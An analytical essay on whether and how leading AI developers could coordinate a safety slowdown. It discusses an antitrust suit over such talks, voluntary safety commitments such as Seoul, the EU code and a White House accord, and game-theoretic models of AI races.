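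Amodei foresaw the problem in September. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption to start providing more assurance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both may be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own, but an agreement to limit the pace of development requires companies to act together.

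On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the developers in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that Amodei's essay and the replies by Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an illegal agreement that will make their subscriptions less valuable. They trace the coordination back to the July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The developers did not immediately comment, and it is unclear how far the case had progressed by December.

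The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Musk and Hassabis only expressed support, so the public replies set no limit on anyone's output. The absence of a limit helps the companies in court, but it also made the statements of little use as a joint pledge. A document that named the participants, the trigger and the length of the pause would reassure each developer about the others much more, but it would also give the plaintiffs the evidence they now seem to lack.

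The lawsuit could discourage such a document even if it fails. The plaintiffs cite *Pacing the Frontier* as an early sign of collusion, although it was a public request to the government. Companies may conclude that they should say less to each other, which would make it harder to tell a developer that is unwilling to slow down from one that is waiting for others to do so.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a request by Anthropic for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, but their guidance would not bind state prosecutors. A law that required developers to stop at certain danger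 levels would avoid most of the antitrust problem, and in November Amodei asked for powers along these lines. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had shown little interest in slowing down and said in September that "whoever wins AI wins".

### What an offer that depends on everyone is worth

Critics mainly object that companies give up very little by making these offers, that the offers may serve companies already ahead, and that their conditions may never be met.

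The pledge that binds only if all three firms sign illustrates the complaint about cost. A firm with a cost of 1 would lose 0.2 if the pledge took effect. But if it sees only a 10% chance that both others will sign, its expected loss is 0.02. A slightly better reputation is then enough reason to sign, even though the firm hopes the pledge will fail. An offer that depends on everyone is therefore the weakest evidence of a company's willingness when it is least likely to take effect. Anthropic's June offer risked even less, since it was not binding.

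Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same criticism, describing the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. Earlier appeals support this. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer paused, and Felstead suspects none could be confident the others would follow.

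The prospects in 2026 were not obviously better. Chinese state media attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back, and the essay gave them some grounds by proposing to slow AI down while preserving America's lead. The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two developers by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. That case ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it is deprived of chips. If the model is right, Amodei's proposed chip controls might limit the damage from a Chinese refusal but would not make China more willing to join.

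Some critics object that the developers calling for a slowdown could gain from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's own essay gives Karpf some support, since it says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time without sacrificing commercial advantage. A leading company has less to lose from a joint slowdown than one trying to catch up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that strict safety rules could shut out smaller competitors and developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

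Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei replied to similar criticism in August by saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading companies. Whether they do depends on the details of the rules. An offer can be self-interested and still sincere, since a company that loses little from a joint pause is more likely to carry it out, just as the firms with the lowest costs join first in the model. Trailing companies are harder to persuade because they would have to give up their chance to catch up, and they may want something in return.

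Supporters see a benefit even in non-binding statements. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Before July, a researcher who wanted a slowdown might have thought that few people at rival companies agreed. Afterwards, more than a thousand of them had signed and could see who else had.

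In the three-firm example, joining alone was worth 0.21 after a first round in which no firm joined, which was too little for any firm to do it. If all three could then prove that their costs were below 0.8, that value would rise only to 0.24, still less than the lowest remaining cost of 0.351. Once one firm joined, one of the other two would certainly complete the pair eventually, but each would keep waiting for the other to do it.

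Proof that firms are willing to slow down would help much more if they could then agree on which of them should act. Two named firms could join at once, because neither would have reason to doubt that the other would join. General support for a slowdown among AI developers is therefore most useful as preparation for an agreement that names who will do what, but antitrust law makes that kind of agreement dangerous.

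Evidence that a company is willing to slow down is stronger when the company has given something up, so Anthropic's delayed training run is better evidence than its June offer. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, that new models continued to come out in the autumn, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The delay was probably real, because the company had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risks. Investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a heavy loss, since Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, though purchases by index funds may have contributed.

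If evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm when training was due to start, when it did start and how much research continued in the meantime, rivals would have better reason to believe the delay was real and would learn more about what Anthropic might do in a joint slowdown. A six-week delay by one developer is still weak evidence of how all of them would handle a year-long pause, which would require a far greater sacrifice from each company and last longer than the usual lead of one over another.

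## Commitments AI developers signed together

AI developers have not signed a joint promise to slow down, but they have signed other promises about safety. The most prominent are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. None of them needed a minimum number of signatures, and each attracted most of the leading American developers:

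| Company | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

### Seoul and Brussels

The British and South Korean governments convened the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and East Asia made their commitments together. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company considered intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Companies chose the levels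 themselves, and nobody could penalise them for breaking the promise.

Publishing a framework required little extra from the leading companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all done so before the summit. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them Seoul signatories, which left eight of the twenty signatories without one. xAI had only a draft ready in time for the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety information, but Google said it was keeping them.

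Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the EU code. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show this in some other way. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess risks before release, report serious incidents, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable.

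Companies joined the code one after another. The Commission published the text on 10 July, and OpenAI said the next day that it would sign. Anthropic followed on 21 July and Google on 30 July, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the others as harmful to innovation. By 1 August more than two dozen companies had signed, none of them Chinese. Outsiders know little about how well the signatories have complied, because much of the evidence goes to the Commission's AI Office in confidence.

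### The White House accord

The accord grew out of a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September 2026. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the idea there with House Speaker Mike Johnson and then with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Zuckerberg sent round a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September, and Huang helped gather support for it.

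Six companies signed at the lunch. Trump told reporters that a large group of AI leaders had signed, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). But the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, two executives of the software company Palantir and the founder of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

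The document is one page long. Each signer agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them.
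4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Their commitments do not depend on what other companies do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

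The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to an analysis on Mondaq, the text omits penalties, a supervising agency, auditor qualifications, testing methods and any requirement to publish the results. It also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors. A company could therefore hire a friendly auditor, keep the report private and still claim to have complied.

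The accord added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. Both had offered outside evaluators employee-level access on 12 September, and OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024. The other four probably had more to do, but all had signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks for managing severe risks. The accord is firmer on outside evaluations than the Seoul text, under which companies were to consider them "as appropriate". But it is weaker in that it does not commit a company to stop if it cannot make a model safe.

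At first there were no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it met the six companies and announced four milestones. A Reuters report carried by CNA quotes the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do | How firmly they promised it |
|---|---|---|
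| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | They "will aim" to |

For the last milestone, the White House wrote only that companies would aim to have a committee meet by the end of January. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on the news site Semafor, describes this more strongly, as a promise to establish the committees by then. It also reports that the task force and the companies had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. Until they do, a company can meet the January deadline with standards that cover very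 little.

None of these dates had passed by early December, so evidence of compliance was limited. The strongest evidence was OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators, which Mowshowitz thinks plausibly fulfil the accord. The agreements go beyond the accord in one way, because Apollo Research will publish its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

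### Why signing did not stall

One possible explanation is that a host brought the companies together to sign at the same moment, so none could wait for the others. The three-firm example gives this little support, because the firms succeeded in 32% of draws when they had to decide once and simultaneously, compared with 68.5% when they could wait and watch. A common signing date prevents delay, but a firm that signs may still be the only one. The EU code also counts against this explanation, since companies announced their decisions over three weeks and kept signing after Meta had refused.

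A host can also help by letting companies find out in advance who else will sign. Zuckerberg and Huang had sounded out the guests before the lunch, so an executive who signed probably knew that several others would too. Cashman's secret collection of signatures works on the same principle, although nobody has reported that any company's agreement to the accord depended on the others'.

Cheap duties are a better explanation, but they are not enough by themselves. Suppose the duties in the three-firm example cost only a tenth as much and do only a tenth as much good. Every term in the firms' calculation shrinks by the same factor, so they still succeed in 32% of draws. Cheapness helps if signing also brings a reward that does not depend on the others, such as goodwill from the government. If that goodwill is worth 0.05, these are the results of a single, simultaneous decision:

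| Duties | Range of costs | Benefit if at least two firms sign | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 42% |
| A tenth as demanding | 0 to 0.1 | 0.08 | 87% |

If the goodwill were worth 0.1, every firm would sign the cheap version, whatever its costs and whatever it expected of the others.

All three commitments rewarded a company for signing even if few others did, so it had no reason to wait. Companies that signed in Seoul could present themselves as responsible, and those that signed the EU code got an easier way to show that they obeyed the law. Signing the accord pleased a president who opposed stricter rules. The signatures are therefore little evidence of whether developers could agree on something that works only if enough of them take part.

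The burden of a commitment does not explain every developer's decision. Microsoft and Amazon accepted the EU code but did not sign the less demanding accord, for reasons that are unclear. Meta, by contrast, refused the EU code and wrote the accord, which fits the idea that it objects to demanding duties.

### When the costly steps fall due

A company gains goodwill when it signs but bears most of the costs later, so a group can collect every signature and still fail to act. In the three-firm example, suppose the goodwill is large enough that all three sign an unenforceable promise to take the costly step. Since each firm would have signed whatever its costs, the firms learn nothing about one another's costs from the signatures. When the time comes to act, they are back in the waiting game. In 27% of draws none of them ever acts, and in another 4% only one does.

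A signature helps more if breaking the promise is embarrassing. Suppose the firms must all decide on the same date, and one that fails to act loses 0.1 in reputation. The cutoff then solves

0.8 × 2c(1 − c) + 0.1 = c,

which gives c = 0.5 instead of 0.375. The success rate rises from 32% to 50%. But if outsiders notice only half of the broken promises, the expected loss is 0.05 and the success rate is 42%. This is why it matters that the accord does not require companies to publish their audits.

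The accord is unlikely to run into trouble at the December and January milestones, because hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size and useful even if rivals don't do it. It will be harder to keep when an auditor finds a problem that takes months to fix, because the company would have to hold back a model while its rivals went ahead. The accord does not specify what the company's board committee must do in that case, so the company could make a small repair, declare the problem fixed and carry on.

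Something similar has already happened to the promise made in Seoul. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Both companies still do the easy part of the commitment, which is to publish a framework, but they have made the harder part depend more on what others do. They now have a reason to wait for others that they did not have when they signed.

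### Wide membership or demanding duties

An agreement that asks for more usually attracts fewer members. Suppose six companies will accept duties that cost up to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively, and that the good an agreement does is proportional to the total cost its members bear. The organiser then faces these choices:

| Cost of the duties to each member | Companies that sign | Total |
|---|---|---|
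| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

An agreement that suits everyone does half as much good as one that suits three or four. But if the goal also needs at least five members, the burden of the duties cannot exceed 2. A high participation threshold therefore pushes an agreement towards terms that its more reluctant members will accept. A slowdown by AI developers would probably have this problem, because one strong developer outside the agreement could overtake the rest.

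The accord seems to match the case in the top row of the table. Zuckerberg, who drafted it, has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, as Rugaber and colleagues note. The text sets no limits on the pace of development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for such limits two weeks earlier, also signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The EU code reduces the trade-off by letting companies sign individual chapters. If xAI had had to accept all of them or none, it might have stayed out, and the safety chapter would have lost a leading developer. But a company can also sign only the chapters it finds least burdensome.

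The trade-off also makes good compliance hard to interpret. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. If all six companies meet the January deadlines, it may be for the same reason.

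### Do shallow agreements lead to deeper ones?

Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters by saying "this is a start," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord itself acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The Mondaq analysis suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than for what it requires now, because lawmakers could keep the four layers and add standards for auditors.

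Protection of the ozone layer is the classic example of this path. In Vienna in 1985, governments agreed to cooperate without promising any cuts. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. But the evidence of damage grew stronger in those years and industry developed substitutes, so the first agreement was not the only cause of the later commitments. The climate convention of 1992 also led to a treaty with binding limits, the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States never ratified it.

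Some of the Seoul commitments have become law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it can fine those that don't. As with the ozone treaties, it is hard to say how much the earlier promise contributed, but it must have made the law easier to accept, because most of the companies concerned already had a framework.

The opposing view is that a shallow agreement replaces a deeper one. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, warns that treating voluntary rules as a permanent solution could lead to "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Companies may want this. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, which favours self-regulation, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies adopt voluntary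 rules partly to keep governments from intervening, and that effective rules do reduce that threat. If so, signing is attractive partly because it helps companies avoid stronger duties.

Events before the accord fit this view. In August, Zuckerberg objected to a proposed national AI regulator in a phone call with Trump, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the people appointed should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, writes that every binding AI review proposed in Washington up to then had become voluntary. These events do not prove that a stricter measure would have passed without the accord, since Trump opposed one anyway.

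Anthropic has continued to call for stronger rules since signing the accord. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei urged Congress to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. He also argued that only a law could secure widespread compliance. By then, Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made such a law more likely. Meta and Nvidia, which did the most to bring about the accord, would be a better test of whether it helps or hinders stronger rules, because they had shown much less interest in such rules before signing.

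## How far the models fit AI developers

A joint slowdown of AI development has something in common with each of the earlier cases but matches none of them closely:

| Case | Parties | Threshold | Is the cost sunk? | Are costs private? | Who sees whom join? | Can a party withdraw? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms that can wait | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Everyone | No | Success in 68.5% of draws |
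| Venice experiment | 4 | 60% of the group's money | Yes | No | Later members see totals | No | Success in 72% of periods in turn, 53% at once |
| Kyoto Protocol | Any party to the climate convention | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | Little before it took effect | Partly | Everyone | Yes | Threshold met after seven years |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 required states | All 44 | Little before it takes effect | Partly | Everyone | Yes, and Russia did | 35 of 44 after thirty years |
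| March pledge | Anyone | 100,000 | No | Yes | Everyone sees the total | Yes, in practice | 1,056 pledges by the end of May 2026 |
| White House accord | 6 signers | None | Most costs come later | Partly | Everyone sees the signatures | Yes, in practice | All six signed, first deadlines at the end of 2026 |
| Slowdown by AI developers | Perhaps ten | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Promises are public, conduct is mostly hidden | Yes | No joint slowdown by early December 2026 |

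Only the slowdown combines an unknown threshold with conduct that the other parties can't see. Battaglini and Palfrey assume that the threshold is known, that the parties can see each other's conduct, and that nobody can undo a decision to join.

### A few parties, known by name

The members in the model are interchangeable, whereas the leading AI companies are few and their heads answer each other in public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulation within five weeks in the summer of 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wanted a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, and Altman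 wanted an international forum led by the United States.

Small numbers make it easier to name the firms that must act, but these three had not yet settled who should decide.

AI developers' costs are only partly private information. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Rivals can infer that a long pause would hurt a company with such commitments. But they can't see how much its leaders fear a catastrophe, so they don't know how large a loss those leaders would accept to avoid one.

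### Who would have to slow down

One strong developer outside an agreement could overtake the rest, so the threshold may be met only if every developer able to reach the frontier joins. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes fears that an American slowdown would give the lead to China, where open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) are catching up.

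The number of developers who must join probably depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If three companies are six months ahead of everyone else, they can stop for six months without losing their lead. A two-year slowdown would need to include every developer that could catch up in that time.

Doubt about the threshold can by itself greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose the three firms in the running example decide once and think there is a 20% chance that all three must act instead of two. The cutoff falls from 0.375 to 0.25, and the chance of success falls from 32% to 13%. If the firms put the chance that all three are needed above 37.5%, none of them acts.

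*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research mostly finds that uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation. Experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that cooperation recovers only when people know the threshold to within a narrow range. In the 2026 paper's model, members can pay to learn the threshold, which makes groups more successful if the information is cheap and less successful if it is expensive. When buyers share what they learn, cooperation begins at lower levels of risk. This is an argument for shared research on which AI developers could reach dangerous capabilities, and how soon.

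### Pauses that can end at any time

A developer that pauses can resume later, so it loses the progress it missed but not its whole investment. This makes going first safer. If a firm in the one-shot example recovers half its cost when it is the only one to pause, the cutoff rises to 0.46 and the chance of success to 45%. Full recovery would make pausing equivalent to signing the two-signature pledge, which succeeds 53% of the time.

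The same freedom also makes success less secure, because a firm can resume development even after enough others have joined. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their Seoul promises within two years of making them.

### What rivalry changes

AI developers compete with each other, unlike the three firms, and this has two opposite effects on the incentive to pause. A pause costs a company less if a rival pauses too, because fewer customers leave. But a company that carries on while its rivals pause can take customers from all of them.

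Suppose first that the cost of acting halves when at least one other firm acts. A firm at the cutoff is then indifferent when

1.6c(1 − c) = c × [(1 − c)² + ½(1 − (1 − c)²)].

If instead the cost stays the same but a firm that stays out gains an extra 0.2 when the other two act, the condition is

1.6c(1 − c) − 0.2c² = c.

The results for a single decision are:

| Change to the example | Cutoff | Chance of success |
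|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 32% |
| Acting costs half as much if another firm acts | 0.65 | 72% |
| Staying out brings an extra 0.2 if the other two act | 0.33 | 26% |
| Both | 0.56 | 58% |

With these numbers, rivalry helps on balance. The extra gain from staying out would have to be about 0.8, as large as the benefit, to offset the lower cost.

Cooperation is more fragile if all three firms must act. Suppose both effects apply, and a firm that stays out still gets the extra 0.2 although the goal then fails. Everyone acting is now an equilibrium, because even a firm whose cost was 1 now bears only 0.5 of it and receives a benefit of 0.8, a net gain of 0.3 compared with 0.2 from staying out. But firms reach this equilibrium only if each thinks the others are at least 85% likely to act, and otherwise nobody acts. If the extra gain from staying out exceeds 0.3, the equilibrium disappears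 and no firm acts, whatever it expects of the others.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

These two outcomes correspond to the main competing descriptions of the AI race. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer a joint slowdown. Axios describes the companies' position this way. In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each party prefers to slow down if the others do and to race if they don't. A first mover loses in both games if nobody follows. But once its rivals are sure it has slowed down, they keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down too in an assurance game.

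In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculate how the size of a shared risk determines which game two countries are in when each could speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Both countries bear the risk if either speeds up. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second 4, and a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Its expected gain, before counting the risk, is 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2. If the expected harm to it from the risk is less than 1.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is greater, each holds back as long as the other does.

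In both cases, a country that holds back alone gives up 1.2 and makes nobody safer, because one country speeding up is enough to create the whole risk.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the probability of a catastrophe to determine which game the parties are in. If winning has value W and a catastrophe has value −D, they are in an assurance game when that probability exceeds W / (W + D). For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. A commenter pointed out that some leaders may see superintelligence as their chance to escape death from old age, which would raise W and therefore the threshold.

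Both descriptions can therefore be right about different developers. At that nine-to-one ratio, an executive who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 20% would stop if the others did. Developers can't see each other's estimates, so they have private information, as in the waiting game. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out both private information and decisions made at different times.

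*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the prisoner's dilemma on different grounds, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that holds back first may make others less likely to race, a benefit left out of a model in which everyone chooses at once.

A developer may also see no benefit in a slowdown. If all developers prefer a joint race to joint restraint, the situation is a *deadlock*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses per-round payoffs of this kind, with two unsafe players earning 2 each and two safe players earning 1 each. Over the whole game, players who are always safe can expect 59, while players who are always unsafe can expect 68 times their chance of avoiding a disaster. Joint caution therefore has the higher expected payoff only if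 the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Developers who think the risk is lower expect to lose from a joint slowdown, so they do not share a threshold public good with those who want one.

### Races in which firms cut corners

Race models add a choice between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that decide at the same time how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In one case, two teams don't know their own or each other's capability, precautions matter as much as capability, and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

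In this model, a team that takes more precautions than its rival lowers its own expected payoff if the rival doesn't respond. Raising its precautions from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, reduces its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the rival could see this before choosing, its best response would be to raise its own precautions to 0.69, giving the first team 0.31 and the rival 0.42. Visible caution can therefore benefit a team even in a race to the bottom, though the team that moves second benefits more.

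In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The force of these results depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that AI development may have no finish line. They think companies are more likely to cooperate under these conditions:

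- They trust each other.
- They gain a lot from mutual cooperation.
- They lose little if others don't reciprocate.
- They gain little by exploiting others' restraint.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the three-firm example, refunds for a firm that acts alone improve the third condition, while the extra gain from staying out worsens the fourth.

### A leader that slows down first

In the models so far, rivals have little or no chance to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. The paper compares *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then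 keep to the speed of safety research.

If the risk is low, the game is a deadlock, in which firms starting level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing and both earn more by racing. If the risk is in a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. If the risk is high, racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

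One of the paper's examples from the middle range shows how little a leader may risk by slowing down first. The leader earns 0.345 if it races on, and 0.340 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to resume racing. If the rival also slows down once they are level, the leader earns about 0.370, by the same formulas. Slowing down first is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will follow. The three firms need far more confidence because they cannot take back their step. In this example, however, the leader starts only slightly ahead of its rival and level with safety research. If it is further ahead of either, it may prefer to race on.

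This model contains no prisoner's dilemma as long as firms see each other's progress, but secrecy can create one. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could race for months before anyone noticed. With the same numbers but a constant risk, keeping the agreement is worth 0.40. Breaking it is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately, but the value rises toward 0.42 the longer detection takes. If the delay is long enough, each firm would gain by cheating, even though both would prefer that everyone kept to the pace. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for evaluators inside companies, who could report progress before a model is released.

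Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information makes a race more dangerous. When the two teams in their example learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The two results are compatible because those teams learn about each other's strength and then choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what a rival does and can respond. An evaluator may therefore help to sustain restraint by confirming that a company has slowed down, but may make two companies less careful by revealing that they are close in capability.

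### What would tell the descriptions apart

The descriptions differ in what they predict when one developer visibly slows down:

| Description | What rivals do | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Race on | They oppose a slowdown even if it binds everyone |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race on | They accept a binding rule for all but break voluntary agreements |
| Assurance game | Join once they trust the others | Reliable verification quickly leads to a joint slowdown |
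| Race with time to respond | Catch up, then slow down | They stop gaining once they are level |
| Waiting game | Leave the next step to each other | They join faster when nobody else can complete the group |

A rival's speed just after the leader slows down is weak evidence of which model fits, because the rival races at first in several of these cases. Its behavior after catching up is a better test. It would overtake the leader in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably too short to test this.

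A developer in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome a binding law that restrains everyone, so opposition to such a law could be a sign of deadlock. But a company may also oppose a law because it distrusts the regulator or thinks the rule favours a competitor.

Who goes first also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) distinguishes between a frontrunner, which may be able to pause from a position of strength, and a laggard, which is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A slowdown by a laggard would therefore be stronger evidence that it fears a catastrophe, but would put less pressure on others to respond.

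### The closest model so far

No published work appears to apply Battaglini and Palfrey's private-cost waiting model to AI developers. The closest match is *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms develop a dangerous technology and each can stop for good. A firm wants to stop once the chance of disaster from a little more development exceeds the percentage by which it would raise the firm's profits. If both firms are rational, each knows the other is, and each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where two equally advanced firms would want to stop, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will follow.

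If news of a stop arrives late, each firm would rather stop second, as in the waiting game. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both are willing to stop. In a middle range of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and when trust is high enough, they almost certainly stop. Faster detection can do harm in the middle range, because a firm loses less by waiting for proof and is therefore more tempted to let the other stop first.

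This resembles the stall, since a silent rival may be waiting or may never be willing. But here a firm doesn't know whether its rival would ever stop, whereas the members in Battaglini and Palfrey's model have hidden costs that vary continuously. Both firms must also stop to end the danger, so neither can hope that a third party will take the second step, as each firm could in the three-firm case. Whether AI developers are tempted to leave that step to others depends on the threshold. If a slowdown needs all of them, the main obstacles are distrust and the profits of racing on alone. If a few leading companies would be enough, each may still wait for the others.
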